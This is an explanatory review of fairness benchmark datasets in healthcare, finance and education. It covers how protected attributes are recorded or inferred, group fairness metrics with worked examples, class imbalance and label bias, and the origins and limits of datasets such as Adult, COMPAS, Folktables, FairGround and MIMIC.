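# Fairness benchmark datasets in healthcare, finance and education, and the bias and class imbalance in them

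## What a fairness benchmark dataset contains and what is measured on it

A fairness benchmark dataset is a collection of records about people that researchers use to measure whether a predictive model treats some groups worse than others. Hospitals, banks and schools use such models to estimate which patients will be readmitted, which borrowers will repay a loan and which students will drop out. A model learns patterns from thousands of past records with known outcomes and applies them to new people. These patterns may fit one group better than another, so that the model overlooks, for example, sick women more often than sick men. Researchers use the benchmark dataset to count how often such errors occur in each group.

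Each row of the dataset usually represents one person, but sometimes one hospital stay or one loan application. The columns hold features, a label and protected attributes. Features are the facts the model uses to make predictions, such as age, past bills or test results. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and researchers score its predictions against it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that researchers use to define the groups they compare. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen datasets in these terms. One of them covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005. Its features include a customer's credit history, its label records whether the customer defaulted, and its protected attributes are sex, marital status and education.

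A fairness dataset needs the protected attribute even when the model does not use it as an input, because the other columns often reveal it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. On Adult, a widely used extract from a 1994 US census survey, this model distinguished men from women with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore treat men and women differently even without sex as an input, and detecting this requires data on sex.

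Datasets also differ in which outcome counts as positive. In the Taiwanese data the positive label is a default, so a positive prediction can lead to a customer being denied credit. Ceccon and colleagues instead label as positive the outcome that brings a loan or medical attention. Readers need to know which outcome is positive before interpreting any number, because the same value can indicate opposite harms.

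Researchers use these datasets mainly to compare methods for reducing bias and to audit existing models or services. To compare methods, they train a model with and without each method on the same records and see which version leaves the smaller gap between groups. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, cite a comparison of four such methods on four datasets. They also note that fairness research, unlike image recognition, has no dataset on which the field tracks its progress over the years, probably because researchers do not agree on a single measure to report. To audit a model or service, researchers compare its predictions across groups without training anything.

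An audit needs more from the data than a comparison of methods does. A comparison mainly needs records that are realistic and the same for both methods. An audit of whether a hospital's model is fair to its patients needs records that resemble those patients and labels that are correct. Fabris and colleagues point out that two datasets first used for audits, HMDA (US mortgage application records) and Law School (records on US law students), later became general test data for new methods.

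### Where the protected attribute comes from

Every comparison between groups depends on a column that records each person's group, and that column has its own errors. Each label comes from the person's own answer, an observer's judgment of their appearance, a form someone else filled in for them, or an inference from other information.

Researchers judge other ways of recording demographic attributes against self-report, but people's answers still depend on the options on the form. Fabris and colleagues reviewed more than two hundred datasets and found none in which people had described themselves in their own words. They also found that some curators had removed people who were neither male nor female.

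When people were not asked about their own demographic attributes, a dataset may record an observer's judgement instead. For a set of photographs of members of parliament, a dermatologist graded each person's skin on a standard medical scale. More often, paid online workers record the race they perceive in a face. Columns described as self-reported can also contain observers' judgements. Fabris and colleagues list HMDA as self-reported, but some of its entries are filled in by lenders. Under *Appendix B to Part 1003* of the rules of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates household lending in the United States, a mortgage lender must ask the applicant for ethnicity, race and sex. If an applicant who comes in person declines, the lender must fill in the answer from appearance or surname and report having done so. If the applicant declines by mail, telephone or internet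 form, the lender reports that the information is missing. An observer may choose only broad categories such as Asian, while an applicant may also choose Vietnamese or Korean. An analyst who wants only self-reported data has to filter out the answers that lenders filled in.

Hospital registration staff commonly enter a patient's race and ethnicity at the first visit. At a children's hospital in Kansas City, staff sometimes assumed the answer to avoid asking an awkward question. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) compared that hospital's records with answers from the families of 561 patients, and about three quarters matched. The records were least accurate for children with more than one identity, which families reported for 27% of patients and the hospital recorded for 12%. Klinger and colleagues, cited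 in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, found that health records correctly identified 70.9% of people who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic. Very few people outside these groups were recorded as belonging to them, so the usual error was to leave a member out.

Where there is no record at all, analysts infer the attribute from a proxy. This is routine in American lending outside mortgages, because federal rules generally bar those lenders from collecting race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), on which US regulators relied in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. For surname s, place g and racial group r it computes

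P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [the sum of the same product over all groups].

The census publishes the first factor, the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group that lives in that place. Suppose 60% of the people with some surname are White and 40% are Black, and the neighbourhood holds 1 in 10,000 of all White residents but 5 in 10,000 of all Black residents. The products are 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White and 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for Black, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.0002 / 0.00026, or about 77%.

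BISG assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Its overall error rate is 15.1% on voter files from Florida, where voters report their race, according to *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested a version that also uses first names. In six states, it correctly classified about 91% of White voters, 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women, but only 64.8% of Asian men and 55.2% of Asian women. Marriage explains much of the difference between the sexes, because a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race is assigned the race probabilities of his surname. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had done this, the method identified 10.9% as Hispanic from their current surname and 50.6% from their earlier one.

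Such errors can widen or narrow a measured gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and 30 of every 100 people whom the method places in the second group belong to the first. If those 30 are typical of their own group, the second group's measured approval rate will be 46%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 14. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this for regression analysis, in which each estimated group effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true ones. But the misplaced people are often not typical. *STRATA* cites evidence that BISG tends to misclassify members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White, which removes better-off people from the inferred minority group and can widen the gap. Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance prices in North Carolina.

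Missing entries are a related problem because they may be more common in one group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that before attributing a change in the result to missing entries, an auditor needs to know how much the result varies between two runs on complete data.

### Rates, group measures and a worked example

For example, a hospital model might flag patients likely to return within 30 days so that a nurse can telephone them. The positive label means that the patient returned in that time, and group 2 is the protected group. Each patient falls into one of four cells according to the model's prediction and the patient's label. The measures that follow are all calculated from the counts in these cells.

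| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
| Positive label | 160 | 20 |
| Found by the model (true positives, TP) | 120 | 12 |
| Missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (false positives, FP) | 64 | 18 |
| Correctly left unflagged (true negatives, TN) | 576 | 162 |
| Accuracy, (TP + TN) / people | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| True positive rate (TPR), TP / (TP + FN) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
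| False positive rate (FPR), FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate, (TP + FP) / people | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The true positive rate is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients who don't return whom it flags. The selection rate is the share of all patients whom it flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who return.

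The model has similar accuracy and false positive rates in the two groups, but it misses 40% of the group 2 patients who will return, compared with 25% in group 1. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because most patients do not return, and the model classifies those patients equally well in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positives and negatives, which is 0.825 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 2.

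Most group fairness measures are the difference between two groups in one of these rates. The formulas here follow *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024), which subtracts the unprotected group's rate from the protected group's. A difference of zero means the groups have equal rates.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
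|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | selection rate₂ − selection rate₁ | −0.08 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR₂ − TPR₁ | −0.15 |
| Predictive equality difference | FPR₂ − FPR₁ | 0.00 |
| Equalized odds (a condition) | TPR₂ = TPR₁ and FPR₂ = FPR₁ | fails on TPR |
| Predictive parity difference | precision₂ − precision₁ | −0.25 |

Le Quy and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which turns the first value into +0.08, and researchers do not always state which order they use. They also measure equalized odds by adding the absolute gaps in the true and false positive rates, here 0.15 + 0 = 0.15. All of these metrics describe a model at one threshold, the score above which it flags a patient. Education researchers often prefer ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which covers every threshold.

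A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next, and better engineering does not always help. Suppose the hospital improves the model so that it finds 15 of the 20 returning patients in group 2 and raises no more false alarms. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and equalized odds holds. The selection rate in group 2 is still only 0.165, against 0.23 in group 1, and its precision is 0.45 against 0.65. The cause is the base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive, which is 0.20 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2. Selection rate and precision both depend on it:

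selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

precision = TPR × base rate / selection rate.

When base rates differ between groups, a model with equal true and false positive rates across the groups will have unequal precision, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. Brzezinski and colleagues note that many fairness measures are incompatible in this way, so a dataset cannot show that a model is fair in every sense.

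The choice among these measures depends partly on how much one trusts the label. Statistical parity is the only measure in the table that ignores the label. Le Quy and colleagues consider this a weakness, since a model that flags the wrong people at equal rates in each group would still satisfy the measure. Ceccon and colleagues find it useful where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain, as in credit and hiring. They recommend equal opportunity for settings such as medicine, where the label is reasonably reliable and a missed case does the most harm.

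### Missing people, scarce outcomes and wrong labels

Brzezinski and colleagues describe a dataset's make-up with two ratios. The imbalance ratio (IR) is the share of records that are positive, and the group ratio (GR) is the share that come from the protected group. For both, 0.5 means balance. In the hospital example, IR is 180 / 1,000 = 0.18 and GR is 200 / 1,000 = 0.20. Only 20 of the 1,000 records belong to patients in group 2 who returned, even though neither ratio looks extreme. The group's true positive rate is calculated from those 20 records alone. If the model had found one more of these patients, the rate would have risen from 0.60 to 0.65, so sampling error matters a lot in these comparisons.

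A low GR means group imbalance, which is not necessarily a fault. If a fifth of the hospital's patients belong to group 2, a representative sample of 1,000 records would contain 200 from that group. A representation gap exists when a group, place or protected attribute is missing from the data, or scarcer there than in the population concerned, and finding one requires a figure from outside the dataset. Fabris and colleagues distinguish datasets that include groups in proportion to the population, as census offices do, from datasets that include them in equal numbers for precise comparisons. Datasets of the second kind are balanced but do not match the population's proportions.

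Whether underrepresenting a group makes a model unfair depends on whether the features predict the outcome in the same way for every group. Suppose that among patients with a certain set of readings, 45% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 return. A model that cannot tell the groups apart learns the average, weighted by group size. With four records from group 1 for each one from group 2, the average is 48%, and a model that flags patients at 50% does not flag these. With equal numbers the average is 52.5%, and the model flags them. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves this in general and shows that, under certain conditions, the gap between groups grows at least in proportion to the excess of the larger group. However, when Ceccon and colleagues gradually removed the disadvantaged group from their training records until none were left, the gap in true positive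 rates hardly changed in most of their datasets. The features in those datasets probably predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups.

Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than another, and it can be severe even in a dataset that includes everybody. Suppose 1 application in 100 is fraudulent, and a model has the same rates as the hospital model had for group 1: it finds 75% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants. Out of 10,000 applications, it would flag 75 fraudulent ones and 990 honest ones, so its precision would be 7%. A model that flags nobody would be 99% accurate without finding any fraud. Adding more people from the protected group doesn't reduce the imbalance if fraud is just as rare among them.

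Label bias, where the label departs from the outcome of interest more for one group than for another, is harder to see because the counts can look normal. A hospital's records show only the returns the hospital knows about. Suppose that 8 more patients in group 2 fell ill again and went to a different hospital, so their records wrongly say they did not return. The model's real true positive rate for group 2 then depends on how many of the 8 it flagged, which the dataset cannot show. If it flagged all 8, they are among its 18 false alarms, and the real rate is 20 out of 28, or 0.71, close to group 1's 0.75. If it flagged none, the real rate is 12 out of 28, or 0.43, and the gap between the groups is about twice the measured one.

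## Which datasets researchers use and how the usual ones arose

Fairness researchers rely heavily on a few datasets, and the two most common come from outside healthcare, finance and education. Fabris and colleagues found 226 datasets in 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from seven large conferences and a series of workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article, partly because some of them are not public, and nine appeared in ten or more. Adult, a census extract, was the most used, with 118 articles. COMPAS, a file on criminal defendants in Florida, appeared in 81, and German Credit, a set of loans from a bank in southern Germany, in 35.

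The other six were Communities and Crime (26 articles), Bank Marketing (19), Law School (17), the celebrity photographs in CelebA (16), the film ratings in MovieLens (14) and the Taiwanese credit card data (11). Three of the nine come from banks, one comes from education and none concerns health.

Two later counts show that the habit has lasted. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) counted the datasets in group fairness papers at two major conferences in 2023. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed 95 papers by software engineering researchers, with a search that ran to September 2025. A dash in the table means the count does not list the dataset.

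| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues, 558 articles, 2014–2021 | Simson and colleagues, 2023 papers | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 95 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 13 | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 8 | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 | 4 | 37 |
| Communities and Crime | 26 | 5 | – |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | 3 | 27 |
| Law School | 17 | 4 | – |
| Taiwanese credit card data | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) | – | – | 17 |
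| Heart Disease | – | – | 14 |
| Student Performance | – | 2 | 11 |
| Newer census tasks (from 2021) | – | 10 | – |

The columns cover different kinds of paper, so they do not show a trend. Adult appears in about a fifth of the papers in the first column and half of those in the third, probably because the first column includes many studies of images and text, for which Adult is unsuitable.

Papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight bias-reduction methods that use large language models with eight older ones. The older methods were fairer and more accurate, but the comparison used only Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit card data. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested their model mainly on newer census data, then on six other datasets, including Adult,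 COMPAS and German Credit.

Researchers have some good reasons to stay with familiar datasets. A new method is easier to judge on the data that earlier methods used. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts serious objections to COMPAS but still uses it, because the paper improves on a method that other researchers had presented on COMPAS. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes the three most popular datasets because the field treats them as its standard test, and adds three newer census tasks because the popular datasets have faults. Fabris and colleagues point out that a familiar dataset also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the method. These reasons apply when researchers compare methods, but not when someone audits a bank's or a hospital's model.

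COMPAS did much to form these habits, although it comes from criminal justice. The dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the tool's scores for more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, added their later arrests and published the data. They concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, defended it with different fairness measures, and the dispute prompted much of the theory on why such measures conflict. The label records a new arrest, not a new offence, so it depends partly on where the police patrol. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also identified a selection error in the data. ProPublica could not follow people screened after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It dropped those who had not reoffended but kept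 998 who had. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorts precision but leaves the false positive rate unchanged.

### Adult, a survey extract from 1994

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the Adult dataset to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test data, in 1996. They meant it for comparing learning algorithms in general, and fairness researchers took it up more than ten years later. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994. The features include age, education, occupation, sex and race, and the label records whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

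In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trace the use of the UCI Adult dataset in fairness research to a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it records protected attributes. An influential method from 2013 made it more popular, and software packages such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn now include it as an example. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used it.

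For most of that time nobody had documented where the records came from. The description cited only a "1994 Census database", and the Census Bureau publishes several. Ding and colleagues looked for a match for each column of Adult among more than 400 survey variables, accepting a variable only if every row in Adult had an exact counterpart in the survey. Thirteen of the fifteen columns matched exactly, and country of birth matched almost exactly. The remaining column, "fnlwgt", is a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample represent the population. It does not describe the person, so it has no obvious use as a model feature.

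The survey's strengths are that trained interviewers collected the answers and people reported their own attributes. However, about 7% of rows have missing values, respondents in household surveys tend to under-report their income, and the Census Bureau capped large capital gains at $99,999 to protect privacy. The race column also puts Asian people and Pacific Islanders in a single category.

The larger problem with Adult is its prediction task. Fabris and colleagues doubt that predicting income from a person's circumstances has much social use. Kenfack and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts whether a client will earn more than $50,000, but a bank can usually ask for proof of income. No decision depends on the label, so it is hard to say whom a false positive or a false negative would harm.

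The $50,000 threshold is also a problem because the median income in the United States in 1994 was $26,000, and few women or Black people earned nearly twice that. The table compares the share of each group below the threshold with the accuracy of a simple logistic regression model that Ding and colleagues trained on Adult.

| | Below $50,000 in the US, 1994 | Accuracy of logistic regression on Adult |
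|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

Logistic regression is more accurate for women and Black people than for everyone else, which is unusual, but its high accuracy for these groups comes mostly from class imbalance. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right for roughly 89% of women and 88% of Black people. Logistic regression improves on that by only three or four points for these groups, compared with nine points overall.

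Ding and colleagues then tested how far results on Adult depend on the $50,000 threshold. Their reconstruction includes each person's actual income, so they could train new models with thresholds from about $6,000 to $70,000. Both accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially. They also applied three common bias-reduction methods, which act before, during and after training. Equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The method that acts during training enforced statistical parity, but its equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people had a positive label that uncertainty in the true positive rates made the methods hard to compare. A paper that reports reducing bias on Adult with little loss of accuracy has therefore shown this only for the $50,000 threshold.

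### The newer census tasks

Ding and colleagues proposed a replacement, which researchers often call Folktables after the software that supplies it. It uses the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which people must answer by law. The table lists its five prediction tasks, using the 2018 data for the whole country. The "baseline" is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best model they tried.

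| Task | People included | Question | Records | Baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Over 16, in work, income of at least $100 | Income above $50,000? | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Public health insurance? | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Aged 18 to 35 | Same address a year ago? | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
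| ACSEmployment | Aged 16 to 90 | Employed? | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Over 16 and employed | Commute longer than 20 minutes? | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Every task includes age, sex and race. Each task has 255 versions, because researchers can choose any of the fifty states or Puerto Rico and any year from 2014 to 2018. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, but by 2018 about 37% of the people in it earned more than that. The software also offers other thresholds. ACSMobility is a weak test, since even the best model beats the baseline by only two points.

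The state versions allow comparisons between states that Adult does not. Ding and colleagues applied the same bias-reduction methods in each state and found that the effects varied widely. One method reduced the gap in selection rates by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Another, which sets a separate threshold for each group, lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A model with equal selection rates in the state it was trained on could have unequal rates elsewhere. Adjusting the thresholds separately for each state gave an accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% when they were adjusted once for the whole country, and both approaches nearly closed the gap in selection rates.

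More data did not make the models fairer. On the 1994 records, a standard model identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black ones. On about 1.6 million records from 2018, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 and the two surveys differ. But Ding and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that more data alone would help. The features leave much of a person's income unexplained, so even the best model makes mistakes, and when base rates differ between groups, those mistakes affect some groups more than others.

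The newer tasks seem to be used alongside Adult more than in place of it, judging by the 2023 count of ten uses against thirteen. Researchers also narrow the tasks. Kenfack and colleagues, for example, built 120 tests from five tasks, three protected attributes and eight states, but kept only White and Black people when they compared races. Although the five tasks are better documented than Adult, none of them involves a decision by a lender or a school, and the one closest to healthcare concerns insurance, not illness. Ding and colleagues offer the tasks for studying methods and say they are not a study of inequality in these fields.

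### Missing attributes and missing countries

The standard datasets cover only some of the groups that the law protects. Simson and colleagues listed the protected attributes in six international human rights documents, US lending law and EU hiring law, then checked 36 tabular (row-and-column) datasets that researchers had used in 142 articles. None of the 36 included religion, belief or political opinion, although all eight legal sources protect religion. Three datasets included disability or health conditions, but no experiment that the team could reconstruct used them to compare groups. Many datasets recorded wealth or social status, but researchers rarely treated it as a protected attribute. In the 2023 papers, the team found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but none on religion.

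Privacy law explains part of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and US disability law limits what employers may ask. Some official datasets, such as the US mortgage data (HMDA), also do not record religion. But researchers also ignore attributes that are in their data. Simson and colleagues suggest that wealth gets little attention because it is often the outcome a model predicts or an accepted input, as in credit scoring, and because people tend to see it as earned.

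Data on race cannot substitute for data on religion. US statistics classify people from the Middle East and North Africa as White, so a lender could treat Muslim applicants worse without a gap appearing between racial groups. None of the 36 datasets would let a researcher test for this directly.

Most of the people in these datasets are American. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, searched an online catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for European alternatives to the usual three. They found 22 tabular datasets with an outcome that is clearly good or bad for the person. Fourteen came from the United States, three from Europe, one from Asia and none from Africa or Oceania. Requiring open access and data no more than 25 years old left only Student Performance, a file on pupils at two Portuguese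 secondary schools. It was a poor test of sex bias, because a model trained on it without any correction already treated girls and boys almost equally by two of the paper's three group fairness measures.

### The FairGround corpus

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tried to widen the choice with FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets released in October 2025, ranging from 118 rows to more than 3.2 million. For each dataset they recorded the protected attributes, the country, the licence and which outcome is good for the person. Their software downloads the records from the original source and prepares them in a fixed way, so researchers who accept the default settings work on the same table. None of the seven bias-reduction methods they tested was consistently best across the collection, which is a good reason to use more than three datasets.

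The 44 datasets in the corpus come from only 22 sources, because the corpus counts each version of a dataset separately. The five census tasks each appear in a full and a small version, which makes ten entries. Bank Marketing and German Credit have four entries each, and COMPAS and MEPS have three each. Three of the 22 sources are artificial data.

Economics and law each make up 23.4% of the corpus, finance 12.7% and education 10.7%. Four of the finance entries are versions of the same dataset of 1,000 German loans. The education entries include two versions of Law School, two files from Student Performance and a set of Slovenian nursery school applications. Medical data is limited. Arrhythmia has 451 patients and Heart Disease 303, and the three MEPS files, with about 16,000 to 18,000 people each, come from a household survey, not hospital records.

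Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Portugal is second with six, but four of these are files from one bank's telephone campaign and two are from the same pair of schools. Most of the remaining countries, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and Turkey, have one dataset each. Apart from one survey with respondents from around the world, no dataset in the corpus covers Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Simson and colleagues also built a smaller collection of ten datasets, one of them artificial, in which no two come from the same country. They say this collection is not diverse enough.

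### Questions to put to a candidate dataset

Someone choosing a dataset should ask whether anyone makes the prediction in practice, and what happens to the person afterwards. Banks do predict whether customers will default, so German Credit and the Taiwanese data pass this test, whatever their other faults. ACSPublicCoverage does not obviously pass, because a clinic or an insurer can usually look up whether a person has public insurance. If no decision depends on the prediction, a gap in true positive rates does not mean that anyone has lost a loan or a treatment.

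Who remains in a dataset after filtering also matters. COMPAS covers one county. German Credit contains only people the bank lent to, and its curators included extra bad loans to balance the outcomes, so its default rate is higher than the bank's. A lender in Brazil learns little about its own customers from German or American records, however large the dataset.

The labels in Adult come from incomes people reported themselves, those in COMPAS from police decisions about whom to arrest, and those in credit data from bank records of who paid. Each source can introduce a different label bias, so the labels need a separate check.

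Many of these datasets are worryingly old. The German loans date from 1973 to 1975, the Law School records from 1991 and a popular set of hospital records on diabetes from 1999 to 2008. Old data can still be useful. When Ding and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data and tested it on each year to 2018, its accuracy fell slightly but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant. But four years of stability in one American survey is weak support for using data that are thirty or fifty years old, especially in lending or medicine, where the rules and treatments have changed.

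A dataset that is easy to download may still have legal or ethical problems. The FairGround corpus lists no known licence for COMPAS, and Fabris and colleagues warn that the file contains obvious identifiers next to race and criminal history, so anyone can identify the defendants. Other data are harder to obtain. The Dutch census file that Legast and colleagues considered requires approval, and Simson and colleagues had to leave 11 datasets out of FairGround because they were not public or had restricted access. These restrictions protect the people in the records, but they also push researchers in a hurry towards Adult.

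## Health records and health surveys

None of the most popular fairness datasets are about health, but researchers who work on medicine have their own standard datasets. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 studies in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*. Two thirds of the studies used only public data. Together, the studies used 241 public datasets, 226 of which appeared in fewer than five papers. The table lists the tabular sources that recur.

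| Source | What it holds | Papers | Attributes that researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | Records of one Boston hospital | 24 | Age, race, sex, education, language, lifestyle, marital status, socioeconomic status |
| MEPS | US household survey on medical care | 13 | Age, race, sex, socioeconomic status |
| Heritage Health | Insurance claims from a prediction contest | 11 | Age, sex |
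| UCI Heart Disease | Patients examined for heart disease | 8 | Age, sex |
| SEER | US cancer registries | 7 | Age, race, sex, socioeconomic status |
| SUPPORT | Seriously ill hospital patients | 6 | Age, race, sex |
| UCI diabetes data | Hospital stays of people with diabetes | 6 | Age, race, sex, education |
| eICU | Intensive-care records of 208 US hospitals | 5 | Age, race, sex, language, hospital |

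MIMIC also appeared in nine papers that used measurements taken over time and in six that used written notes. Of the 467 studies, 56% examined race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender and 30% age. Religion and sexual orientation appeared in one study each.

Most clinical models are built on private records rather than these sources. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, reviewed 390 studies of models meant to guide clinicians' decisions. Only 16% of the models used open data, and 84% of the studies did not report the racial make-up of their training records. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked at 45 highly cited papers on predicting heart disease and severe COVID-19, and none of them used a fairness metric. Fourteen of the heart disease papers had data on race or ethnicity, and in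 13 of those more than half of the participants came from a single group. Bias-reduction methods that work on MIMIC may therefore behave differently on private records, and outsiders usually cannot check whether they do.

### How people enter the four main sources

| Source | Place | Years | Size | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | One hospital in Boston | 2008–2022 | 546,028 admissions of more than 265,000 people | Death in hospital (11–12% of intensive-care stays) |
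| eICU | 208 hospitals across the US | 2014–2015 | 200,859 intensive-care stays | Death during the stay |
| MEPS | US households | Yearly since 1996 | About 16,000 to 18,000 people in each file that researchers use | Ten or more care visits in a year |
| Diabetes 130-US Hospitals | 130 US hospitals | 1999–2008 | About 100,000 hospital stays | Readmission within 30 days (about 11% of stays) |

MIMIC-IV contains the records of patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, mostly in its emergency department or an intensive care unit. *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (2024) reports that 67% of the patients are White. Fairness studies of MIMIC usually predict death in hospital, readmission, length of stay or diagnoses. *MIMIC-IF* (2021) compared groups by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance type, all of which the hospital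 records.

The number of usable records falls quickly once a study picks a task. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted death among intensive-care patients. They had 22,283 stays after preparing the data and kept 4,400 for testing. The table shows the deaths in that test set; the last row is the total minus the other groups.

| Recorded group | Test stays | Deaths | Death rate |
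|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,997 | 304 | 10.1% |
| "Other" | 666 | 116 | 17.4% |
| Black | 472 | 41 | 8.7% |
| Asian and Hispanic together | 265 | 33 | 12.5% |

They also split the patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance at once, which gave 30 groups. The median group had about 45 patients and five deaths. Their model identified 17 of the 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, but only two of the five among Black women in the "Other" insurance category. Five deaths are far too few to show that the model performs worse for the second group, so even a database of half a million admissions can be too small for comparing such specific groups.

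Death in hospital is a fairly reliable label because staff rarely miss it, but it is a weaker measure of how ill a patient was. A patient who goes home to die counts as a survivor, and the timing of a death can depend on when the family and doctors decide to stop treatment. If these decisions differ between groups, the labels will differ too, even among equally ill patients.

eICU covers many more hospitals, but these hospitals serve very different populations. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the 12 that had more than 2,000 stays each, or 33,615 stays in all. Black patients made up about 1% of the stays in one hospital and 52% in another. The second hospital supplied 8% of the stays but 26% of those of Black patients. A model that works badly there, for example because the hospital measures something differently, will look biased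 against Black patients in the pooled data. An analyst should therefore compare groups within hospitals as well as across them. For Asian patients this is hopeless, since the 12 hospitals together had only 306 such stays, and one of them had three.

Pooling data from different hospitals did not reliably help the small groups either. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 stays from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each group. At one hospital, adding records from any of the other hospitals raised accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it for the "Other" group. They found no significant link between a group's gain and the increase in its share of the training data.

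The US government's Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) samples households, so it includes people who never see a doctor, whom hospital records miss. It leaves out people in nursing homes and prisons. One member of the household usually answers for everybody, so a relative may have reported a person's race. Fairness researchers mostly use a version that comes with the AI Fairness 360 software. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) describes the usual set-up of this version, in which the label is positive for people with ten or more care visits in a year and the protected attribute has two values, White and non-White.

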